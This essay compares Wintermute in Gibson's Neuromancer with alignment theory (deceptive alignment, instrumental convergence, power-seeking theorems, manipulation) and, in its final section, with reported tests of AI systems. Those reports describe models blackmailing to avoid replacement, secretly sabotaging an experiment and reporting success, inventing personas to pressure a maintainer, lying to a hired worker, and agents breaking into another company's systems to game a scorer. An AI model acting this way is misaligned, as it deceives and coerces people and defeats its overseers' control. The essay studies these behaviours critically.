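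In "Meltdown", Land attacks Csicsery-Ronay by name. Csicsery-Ronay had described a "futuristic flu", an illness of the imagination in which a distant future infects the present and reproduces itself there. He called it a weapon that psychopathic children were using against their narcissistic parents. Land quotes this at length, calls its terms "quaintly humanist" and replies, "It's war." Yet the two largely agree that *Neuromancer* shows a technology using people to bring itself about and then leaving them behind. Csicsery-Ronay regrets this and Land welcomes it, a disagreement that no passage in the book could settle.

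The book also can't settle whether Land is right about the world. D'Ancona thinks Land's ideas matter more as AI advances, because Land has long held that "capitalism is AI". A writer in Spike Art Magazine agrees that the subjugation Land predicted has partly arrived, but as a slow erosion of human intellect and worker protections rather than a sudden explosion. These are claims about economies and machines, so citing Wintermute makes them more vivid but adds no evidence for them.

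### One speech, two readings

In chapter 9, the false Julius Deane explains that what Case calls Wintermute is only one part of a "potential entity". The speaker compares itself to a small piece of the left brain of a man with severed lobes, and adds that it is "difficult to say if you're dealing with the man at all". It also qualifies its use of "I" with "insofar as I have an 'I'".

A reader who sees Wintermute as half of a mind will think of it as injured, like a man whose brain has been surgically divided. On this reading, the half that can still talk knows that something is missing, and the merger will make it whole. Until then, Wintermute relies on borrowed faces to compensate for the injury.

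Land rejects this account as "the cute version". He says Wintermute "is not searching for a self in Neuromancer", because it is "intelligence without self" and lacks nothing. He thinks a self confines intelligence, as families and police forces do. On this reading, Wintermute's faces are a disguise, and the merger frees it from its last guard.

Some details of the speech support each reading. Severed lobes are an injury, which favours the first. But a man with severed lobes was once whole, and the novel never shows that the two AIs were. The word "potential" suggests that the larger mind has not existed yet. Wintermute also shows no distress. It treats its doubtful "I" as a fine point of metaphysics and goes on to talk about Armitage, which fits Land's picture better than it fits an injured patient.

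Both readings also treat the speech as a plain statement, although Wintermute is talking to a man whose loyalty it wants. It compares its condition to a brain injury, which Case, with his newly repaired nerves, would understand at once and might pity. The speech isn't necessarily false, since the merger does produce a larger mind, but Wintermute may have described itself as injured to persuade Case rather than because it was.

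The two readings imply different behavior after the merger. If Wintermute was half of a mind and used people to reach the other half, the merged mind has no further reason to use them. If Land is right, the merger removes only one constraint on a process that will move on to the next. The coda mostly supports the first reading, because the merged mind pays the survivors and asks them for nothing. But it has also tampered with the memory of the Turing police, and Land could fairly call them the next constraint.

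The choice of reading also affects who is responsible for the killings. A patient who recovers is still the man whose left brain did those things, so he is responsible for them. On Land's view, there was never anyone to hold responsible. The merged mind behaves like the patient toward Case, because it keeps Wintermute's promise to him even though it says it is no longer Wintermute. But it never mentions the boy who was killed after he hid the key.

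## Testing the novel against theories of instrumental goals and manipulation

Some recent readers treat Wintermute as an early example of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems want what people intend them to want. A page on the novel at the website Metavert, under the heading "AI as Prisoner", describes Wintermute as using people as instruments of its liberation. It suggests that the hard part of alignment may be dealing with an AI that can rewrite its rules, rather than making one obey them. This idea fits the merged mind, which alters the Turing police's records to erase evidence of the crew's crime, better than it fits Wintermute, which cannot remove its own shackles.

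An unsigned essay on the website AI Consciousness Tracker claims, more specifically, that the plot of *Neuromancer* is "deceptive alignment", a danger that safety researchers named in 2019.

### Why "deceptive alignment" fits poorly

Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want. A deceptively aligned system has a different goal, realises that its developers would correct that goal if they knew about it, and behaves well until it no longer has to. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, describe such a system as appearing trustworthy in training and pursuing its own goals once people are using it. Similarly, a new employee might be charming throughout his probation and stop once his contract becomes permanent.

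Wintermute does not fit the concept of deceptive alignment well. Gibson never shows anyone training it or testing its values, so it has no examiner to impress. Deceptive alignment also requires a gap between the goal the makers intended and the goal the system has. If Case's conclusion in the coda is right, Marie-France gave Wintermute exactly the drive she meant it to have, and things went wrong because she died before the rest of her plan was in place. Finally, deceptive alignment involves deceiving the people who train or oversee the system, but Wintermute lies to burglars, colonists and a doorman. It tells Case far more about what it wants than it ever tells its owners or the Turing police.

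The best evidence for the essay's reading is Wintermute's patience. It kept generating the company's ICE for years while a key lay in a drawer. But Wintermute could hide its actions without pretending to have good values, and it never claims to have them. It doesn't hide its actions perfectly either, since the cores eventually tell Ashpool that the AIs are mad.

The essay also makes Wintermute gentler than it is. It says that Wintermute "does not coerce its team", but a few lines later it describes coercion, since the repair to Case's nerves is reversible and Wintermute controls the conditions. It also says that the Turing police let Case go because they cannot prove anything, whereas in the novel they have plenty of evidence and Wintermute kills them.

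One part of the essay survives these objections. This is the claim that an AI clever enough to see what is holding it back will look for a way out, and that its best route is to get help from the people confining it. The claim is about instrumental goals, which have their own literature.

### The thesis of instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, because doing so is useful for nearly any final goal. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected them in any such system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

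In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues for two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and resources.

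Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although almost everyone has a reason to do it. Likewise, an AI with no fear of death would still have a reason to stay in existence if that let it do more for its goal.

He considers keeping one's goals even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to care about any particular body or memory, but if its goal changes, nothing may be left to pursue the old one. He suggests that for such programs, survival might consist in large part of keeping the same goal.

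### What Turner's theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical version of the argument Omohundro and Bostrom had made in words. Its agent acts in a simple world with a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, each action leads to another state, and the agent always chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time.

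In one of their examples, the agent stands at a junction. One exit leads to permanent shutdown, a single state it can never leave. Another leads to a room with two states, and the agent can settle in whichever it prefers. If nobody knows what the agent values, the reward for each state can be treated as a random number between 0 and 1. The average reward in shutdown is then 1/2. In the room the agent can choose the higher of two rewards, which raises the average to 2/3.

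Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* in this way:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* if it acts perfectly, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change the state it is already in. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, and the first fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, which need not involve power over anybody.

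The theorems then concern how many goals favour one action over another. Each goal is an assignment of rewards to states, and shuffling the same rewards among the states produces other goals. If the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow a second, and certain further conditions hold, then for any initial assignment, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

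*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and the cherry or the apple is worth the most in the other four. Staying alive is therefore better under most of these goals, even though the agent has no fear of dying.

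The first paper's results cover only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of perfection and show the same tendency in any decision procedure that is easy enough to redirect from one outcome to another. They also note that the reward used in training does not have to become the trained system's goal. Neither paper proves that an agent will take power away from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that it would, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why.

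### Useful is not the same as pursued

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because the attempt wouldn't be worth it to him. Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about scruples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

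Gallow then tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality alone makes such an agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to keep later choices open. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or collecting resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an empire first.

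Thorstad's main objection to Turner's theorems is that shuffling goals reveals little about any actual agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would produce a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that man. He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By Turner's method of counting, most goals would then favour going there. Either the danger is easy to remove, or the number of options is a poor guide to what a sensible agent will do.

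Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He thinks that power is useful for most goals, but that this often does little to predict what an agent will do, because one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power without knowing its final goal. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the critics have not removed the concern but have changed what its defenders need to show by experiment.

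### Two AIs and the same list

*Neuromancer* cannot confirm the thesis, because Gibson could make his machines do anything. But the novel can still fit the thesis well or badly, and it has two AIs with different aims to compare. The table checks each one against Bostrom's list.

| Instrumental goal | Wintermute | Neuromancer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Protects itself until the run succeeds, then accepts that it will end as it is | Resists the merger and expects to die "in one sense" |
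| Keeping its final goal | Accepts a change that may leave it with different goals | Possibly part of why it resists; it never says |
| Better thinking | Comes with the merger, so it is more a result than a means | No sign that it wants this |
| Technology | Obtains the surgical program and the Chinese icebreaker | Relies on abilities it already has |
| Resources | Makes money by trading information through Armitage | No sign that it wants any |

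Wintermute's final goal is the merger. It wants money to pay people, secrecy because the Turing police would stop it, and control over the crew because it cannot speak the password or pick a lock. It drops each of these when the merger no longer needs it. Wintermute kills Armitage once he is no longer useful, and in the coda the merged mind pays everybody off.

Wintermute's attitude to survival is probably not a counterexample to the theory of instrumental goals, though it looks like one. An agent whose final goal can be achieved once and for all does not need to protect that goal, or itself, afterwards. Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its own goals. Gallow describes an AI that wants to push a certain button as often as possible and can best do so by letting another button change its desires back and forth.

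In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that giving up a goal does not in itself mean failing to take the means to a goal the agent has. On their view, Wintermute's willingness to change would need no justification even if it had not wanted the merger.

The AI Neuromancer behaves more as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict, but the novel doesn't reveal why. The AI may need to survive to go on keeping the dead, which would make its survival instrumental, or it may simply want to live. Bostrom observes that people usually value survival for its own sake and that an AI need not.

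A better test of convergence is to change Wintermute's goal and ask what would stay the same. The Flatline jokes in chapter 10 that an AI can earn itself time to write cookbooks. Suppose Marie-France had built an AI whose only goal was to write them. It would need a working computer, perhaps some money, and enough secrecy to keep the Turing police from wiping it. It would not need Case, Molly, a military virus or 3Jane's password. The theory therefore explains Wintermute's interest in money and secrecy better than it explains the burglary, which follows from Wintermute's unusual goal and the particular locks in its way.

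The two AIs do treat Case similarly. Although one wants the merger and the other wants to prevent it, both enter his mind and use Linda Lee to influence him. Controlling people is not on Bostrom's list, but in this story it serves opposite goals equally well.

The novel also gives little support to the most alarming version of the thesis. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the second. Wintermute is ruthless, but it takes only what it needs for the run. The merged mind may have near-absolute power over the world's data, and Tarsney would expect convergence to matter most at that level of power. But the mind says that things aren't different, though nobody can check this.

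*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories of convergence usually assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas living things have many inconsistent values that hold one another in check. Gibson wrote Wintermute as an unusually pure example of such an optimiser. Thorstad hopes that advanced systems will understand morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal to an extreme. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

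Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a machine may know perfectly well what people want and not act on it. Wintermute illustrates this when it grins while repeating Michèle's moral charge to Case.

### An end that somebody else chose

Wintermute's ignorance of its own purpose fits poorly with theories that begin with an agent and its desires. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, begins with artefacts instead. According to Aristotle, an oak grows by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it for that. Fourie thinks an AI system is like the bed because its ends come from the people who design, train and use it.

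Once someone imposes an end, certain means become necessary. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. Building a house requires bricks and beams, for example, though bricks don't by nature have to become a house. Fourie argues that many instrumental goals arise in the same way. If designers give a system a long-term end in a place where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, even though no designer asked it to. Other instrumental behaviour is accidental, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

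This account suits Wintermute better than the others do, because an artefact doesn't need to know what it is for. That also explains the salmon speech. Marie-France imposed the merger and somebody made the password unknowable to Wintermute, so a human being must speak it. It is accidental that this person is 3Jane and that the man who persuades her is an addict from Chiba.

Fourie also notes that people may impose different ends on different levels of one system, and that these ends can conflict. Wintermute serves both the company's end, which is security, and the founder's end, which is the merger. This conflict is the clearest available explanation of why Wintermute hires burglars to break through ICE that it helps to maintain.

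He concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than try to eliminate them, for instance by limiting what a system can do or how far ahead it plans. Wintermute waited twenty years to use a key, so a shorter planning horizon would certainly have hampered it. But the novel shows a risk in limiting what a system can do. The password restricted Wintermute but left open one route, which ended with a person, and this gave Wintermute its strongest reason to manipulate people.

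Hypothetical necessity shows that somebody had to say the word, but not that anyone had to threaten 3Jane, who could have said it freely. Explaining why an AI that needs people would also pressure them takes a further step, which some arithmetic makes easier to see.

### Pressure without malice

Suppose a plan needs five people to cooperate, and each will do so with probability 0.7 without pressure. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the five decide independently, the plan succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Now suppose that some form of pressure, such as a threat, a lie or a well-chosen gift, raises a person's probability of cooperating to 0.95. If the planner applies it to all five, the plan succeeds about 77% of the time.

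| People under pressure | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| One | 23% |
| Two | 31% |
| Three | 42% |
| Four | 57% |
| All five | 77% |

The planner in this example chooses 77% over 17% because it is the larger number, not because it dislikes anybody. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, also attributes the danger of a superintelligent machine to indifference rather than malice. Turner gives an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the Earth into computing equipment to improve its chances of proving a theorem, with no ill will towards the people living there.

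The gain from pressing someone also grows as the plan proceeds, from about 6 percentage points for the first person to about 20 for the last, because everything else is more secure by then. The person who still holds out near the end is therefore the one most worth pressing, which is uncomfortable given that the story ends with Molly's hands around 3Jane's throat.

A planner with scruples would also count the harm to the people it pressures. If the plan is worth 100 points to the planner, pressuring all five people adds about 61 points of expected value. The planner will therefore leave them alone if it counts the harm to each as worse than about 12 points. This illustrates Thorstad's reply that the pressure follows only if the planner gives people's interests too little weight, and Wintermute never shows that it gives them any weight.

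The planner could also improve the odds without pressure by having two candidates for each job. If only one of each pair had to say yes, the chance of success would be about 62%. Wintermute could perhaps have found a second hacker, but it had no substitute for 3Jane.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that people who notice pressure may resist it. If pressure raises four of the five probabilities to 0.95 but lowers the fifth to 0.3, the plan succeeds only about 24% of the time, and the planner would do much better to leave the fifth person alone. Riviera is the obvious example, since he changed sides as soon as he was out of the crew's reach.

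The risk of discovery also matters. If each act of pressure carries a separate 10% risk of exposing the whole plan, pressing all five people still succeeds about 46% of the time. At a 30% risk, the figure falls to about 13%, which is worse than doing nothing. The break-even risk is roughly 26%. Good policing can therefore make manipulation a poor choice even for an agent with no conscience, but it would have to catch more than the occasional case. The Turing agents did find the crew's trail, but too late to change Wintermute's calculations.

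Real people's decisions also depend on one another. Case goes into the villa because Molly is there, and Maelcum goes because Case does. A model that treats the five people's choices as independent leaves out the loyalties that save the run after its planning has failed.

### A definition of manipulation

The example groups threats, lies and gifts together, but they are different ways to treat a person. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review how philosophers and computer scientists have defined manipulation and reduce those definitions to four questions.

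The first is incentive, or whether the system gains by changing what a person does, believes or wants. One can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the system's goal. The second is intent, which here means only that the system behaves as if it were planning for the effect. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about its inner life. The third is covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. The last is harm, and one test they discuss is whether the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

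In this account, manipulation is covert, which distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. If a person knows about the influence, it is persuasion when he accepts it and coercion when he doesn't. Deception counts as a special kind of manipulation, so one episode can be both.

| Episode | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding Corto as Armitage | Strong: Wintermute needs a commander | Clear: it builds on his obsessions | Almost total | Severe by the end, though he was already catatonic | Manipulation |
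| The poison sacs | Strong: Case must finish the run | Clear: somebody designed them in advance | High until Armitage tells Case, then low | Fear and lost freedom; no lasting injury | Deception, then coercion |
| The false Deane | Strong: it wants Case's loyalty | Clear: it picks a man Case consults | Low: Case knows who is speaking | Slight | An attempt at persuasion, under a borrowed face |
| The Zion prophecy | Moderate: a tug and a pilot | Clear: it composes music to suit the elders | Partial: it gives its name but lets them think it a prophet | Mixed: the colony is paid, Maelcum is wounded | Manipulation by deception, partly successful |

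The first two columns hardly vary because the novel makes Wintermute's goal plain. They would be the hardest to fill in for a real system, whose goal isn't revealed to us as Wintermute's is by the end of the novel. The main difference here is covertness. Armitage doesn't know that anyone made him, whereas Case knows about the poison because Wintermute needs him to know.

The entries in the harm column depend heavily on what each outcome is compared with. It is hard to say whether a few years as Armitage were better for Corto than the ward at Toulon, but the open hatch plainly left him worse off. Case may be better off for having met Wintermute, since Armitage's model predicted he had a month to live, but he would have been better off still with the surgery and without the toxin sacs.

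The scene with the false Deane exposes a gap in the scheme, because influence can be open and unwelcome without involving a threat. Case knows that Wintermute is talking to him, and he objects to what it is doing strongly enough to shoot Deane. Under the rule about awareness and acceptance, the conversation therefore counts as coercion, even though Deane never threatens him. The scene doesn't meet a stricter definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues cite elsewhere, which requires that the victim have only one acceptable choice left.

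*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. When Wintermute taunts Case as Lonny Zone, Case knows who is speaking and can probably guess why, but he punches the glass anyway. Molly believes that Wintermute staged Riviera's show to make her hate Riviera, and she does hate him. Judged by covertness alone, Wintermute would be cleared in both scenes, which is a good reason to consider how the influence affects a person's judgement as well as how well it is hidden.

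## Comparing Wintermute with the behaviour of real AI systems

Researchers have tested whether language models will threaten, persuade or deceive people. In 2026, several AI agents also acted against real people and companies during evaluations by their developers or outside testers. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. This evidence now includes fairly close counterparts to Wintermute's threats and false identities, but none to its twenty-year patience.

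### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test of whether a model would coerce somebody is a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers gave sixteen models from several developers a business goal and access to an invented company's email. A model might learn that the company was about to replace it, that the company's plans conflicted with its goal, or both. It also learned that the person behind the decision was having an affair. In a message quoted by VentureBeat, one model listed who would hear about the affair and then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

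| Model | How often it resorted to blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These threats work like the one about the poison in Case's arteries, but the models only used a secret they found, whereas Wintermute arranged the danger in advance. The models were also trying to avoid replacement or protect their assigned goal, while Wintermute expects to stop existing in its current form when the merger happens.

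The scenario was contrived. According to Fortune (2025), the testers left Claude Opus 4 only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences. Few AI assistants in real offices would come across such useful blackmail material just as they were about to be replaced. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a model with access to a real company's email would threaten anyone. It is still a bad result, because the models could have accepted replacement and seldom did.

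*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress with later models on the original blackmail test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail anyone, but the blackmail rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on recognising the test, although 7% is still far below 96%.

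Lynch and colleagues also searched for new kinds of failure in 2026 models. In one simulation, an agent in an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that it thinks will stop a model from withdrawing its consent to further training. The project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one of those 11, it made the experiment ineffective and reported success. Ten of the other eleven models never hid any interference, though most of them sometimes stopped or changed the work openly.

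This resembles the way Wintermute works against its owners while still maintaining their security. But Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario until particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed, so they warn against using the results to rank models. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

### Persuasion fitted to the person

Wintermute profiles its recruits, but experiments on whether personal information makes a language model more persuasive have had mixed results.

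Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the debates had three turns and participants did not know which kind of opponent they had. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as gender, age and political affiliation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7%, compared with an ordinary debate between two people. If the odds had been even to begin with, the chance would rise from 50% to about 64%.

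Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who received the details did no better than people who didn't. The margin of error for GPT-4 runs from a gain of 26.3% to a gain of 161.4% with the details, and from a loss of 16.7% to a gain of 76.6% without them. These ranges overlap so much that the details may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or only a little, so the figures are less decisive than the survey's conclusion that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's success.

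*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that models were only a little more persuasive when they had personal information about the participant. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the personalised versions, the models had information such as the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes age, gender and party.

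| What the researchers changed | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a system that picked the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |

Models instructed to supply facts were 27% more persuasive than models simply instructed to be persuasive. Techniques based on psychology, such as appealing to the participant's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of one model's persuasive effect remained a month later.

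The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal information with models that didn't. Other work is also divided. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, describes one experiment in which political messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes worked no better than a good general message. In another, messages matched to a reader's personality were usually more persuasive, even when the reader knew an AI had written them. The survey suggests it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation works than whether it works at all.

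None of these experiments tested anything like Wintermute's borrowed faces, so they can't show whether a familiar face would persuade a real person. A model that knows a stranger's age and politics has much less personal information to use than an AI that can copy a dead girlfriend from the listener's memory. The participants also only had to move a slider, whereas Case has to break into a villa.

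The other half of Wintermute's method is choosing what to tell Case and when. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Wintermute likewise gets more out of Case when it appears as the Finn and explains the terminal and the password than when it appears as Lonny Zone and taunts him. But most of what Wintermute tells Case is true, while the most persuasive models in the study made more false claims than the less persuasive ones.

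### Invented identities

An experiment on Reddit came closer to impersonation. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments there without telling the forum's members. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer personal details about the user from earlier posts. The moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish it. In an early draft, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones, but they could not show how much the false identities contributed.

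The Reddit experiment was in one respect worse than most of Wintermute's performances, because the people on Reddit did not know they were talking to a machine, while Case usually knows who is speaking through the Finn or Julius Deane. But people planned the deception, so the experiment is evidence of what AI can do for a manipulator, not of what it would do unprompted.

The closest match for an AI that invents identities for its own purposes comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

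In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer had to approve the change. The agent researched the project's maintainers and pressured one of them through several people it had invented. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

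Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence with the task, which also fairly describes Wintermute's dealings with the Zion elders. Like Wintermute, the agent tried another identity when the first ones failed.

The conditions were unusual, though. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

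Lynch and colleagues mention a case outside any test, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a program for drawing graphs, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to force him to reverse the decision. This is closer to coercion than to disguise, and as in the blackmail study, the threatened harm was to the target's reputation.

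### AI systems that need a person's help

Wintermute hires people to do things it cannot do itself. GPT-4 was the first real system to become famous for something similar, in 2023, when outside testers were evaluating it for OpenAI. It needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had helped it a good deal, including by operating the browser, so the episode is better evidence that GPT-4 would lie to a worker than that it could recruit one alone.

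By 2026 an AI called Luna was managing a shop in San Francisco. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records that Luna lied, monitored its workers and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. The entry attributes the attempted hire to a system error. Luna resembles Wintermute in employing people and deceiving them, but trying to hire somebody in Afghanistan for a Californian shop shows little of Wintermute's cunning.

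Other stories of AI employers have little evidence behind them. The website RentAHuman advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose reporter contacted hundreds of the site's users. Some had paid ten dollars a month to be more visible to AI agents, but none of those the reporter reached had received a job.

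A simulation by Lynch and colleagues is the best counterpart to the password, because the AI in it needs a human to do the one thing it can't. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas finds evidence that the company is about to overstate how well a new model resists misuse. It raises this with the team and then the leadership, who say they are confident in the result. After the launch, a colleague resigns and the evidence disappears from a shared folder. Atlas tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. Atlas can read a channel that it shares with researchers at other companies, but only people can post there.

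Atlas then turns to Jenny, a junior researcher who is afraid of losing her job. It gives her documents she would not have found herself, tells her that outsiders are relying on the false claim, and offers to support her if she acts. It tells her, "I won't ask you to sacrifice your career." In the end, Jenny posts a question that Atlas helped her word to look like routine curiosity.

Atlas faces a problem similar to Wintermute's but handles it more gently. It warns Jenny about the risks, and she keeps coming back to it of her own accord. Lynch and colleagues see moral conflict in its private reasoning rather than calculated manipulation. They still object that it steered an anxious employee into leaking information after the leadership had told it to stop. Jenny was a character played by another AI, and the researchers chose the transcript because it was striking. They have no reliable estimate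 of how often models coach people in this way. In a related count, models rarely leaked the information themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of 20 runs.

### What the agents of 2026 were trying to achieve

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing them on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Many of them had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why agents joined the attack.

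The agents were trying to pass, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found this motive in 97. It found an interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help fellow agents in 21. An agent could have several motives. AI systems classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

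The agents did all of this for an ordinary final goal, to get a good score. They broke into another company's computers because it seemed useful. Many knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so "We should continue."

The agents put more pressure on one another than on people. Some recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to ruin their own chances in an experiment that might help the rest. One agent agreed and then tried to delay the experiment. Another told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent seems to have given in. This is much like the way Wintermute works on Case, except that the target was another AI.

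The agents were much more restrained towards humans. One agent thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data and asked the others to agree. Another vetoed the plan because it would be unwanted contact or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent dropped it. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive humans, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to malicious code. However, none of the agents alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

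The investigation lasted only six days, on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators could not question the main model involved. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 long transcripts, so they may have missed subtler deception.

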